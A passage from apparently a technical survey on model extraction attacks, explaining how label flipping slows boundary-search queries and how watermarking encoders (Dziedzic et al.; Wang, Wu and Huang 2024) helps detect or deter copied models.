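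Flipped labels are more disruptive to attacks in which each query depends on earlier answers. In the boundary search described earlier, ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth, but one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. With 10% of labels flipped, all ten answers are correct only 35% of the time. An adversary can raise this to about 99% by taking the majority of nine closely spaced queries at each step. The majority vote fails only near the end of the search, when the boundary may run between the nine queries. Flipping therefore mainly increases the number of queries this kind of attack needs, in this case ninefold.

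### Watermarks

A watermark can help the provider recognise a copy afterwards, but it doesn't prevent copying. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an encoder so that a small classifier could predict from its embeddings whether a picture was rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. On embeddings from an independently trained encoder, the classifier would be right only about half the time.

The watermark carried over to surrogates trained on the embeddings. For a CIFAR-10 encoder, the difference from an independent encoder was modest (an effect size of 0.07 after 10,000 queries and 0.11 after 50,000) but far too consistent to be chance. The provider has to train the encoder with the watermark from the start or retrain it. The test could also lead to false accusations, because predicting rotations is an established way to train encoders without labels, and an encoder honestly trained that way could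 end up with the same mark.

Wang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, argue that ordinary watermarks detect theft but don't prevent it. Their method adds a randomly chosen watermark to each query before the model processes it, which changes the response. It requires only slight fine-tuning of the target model.
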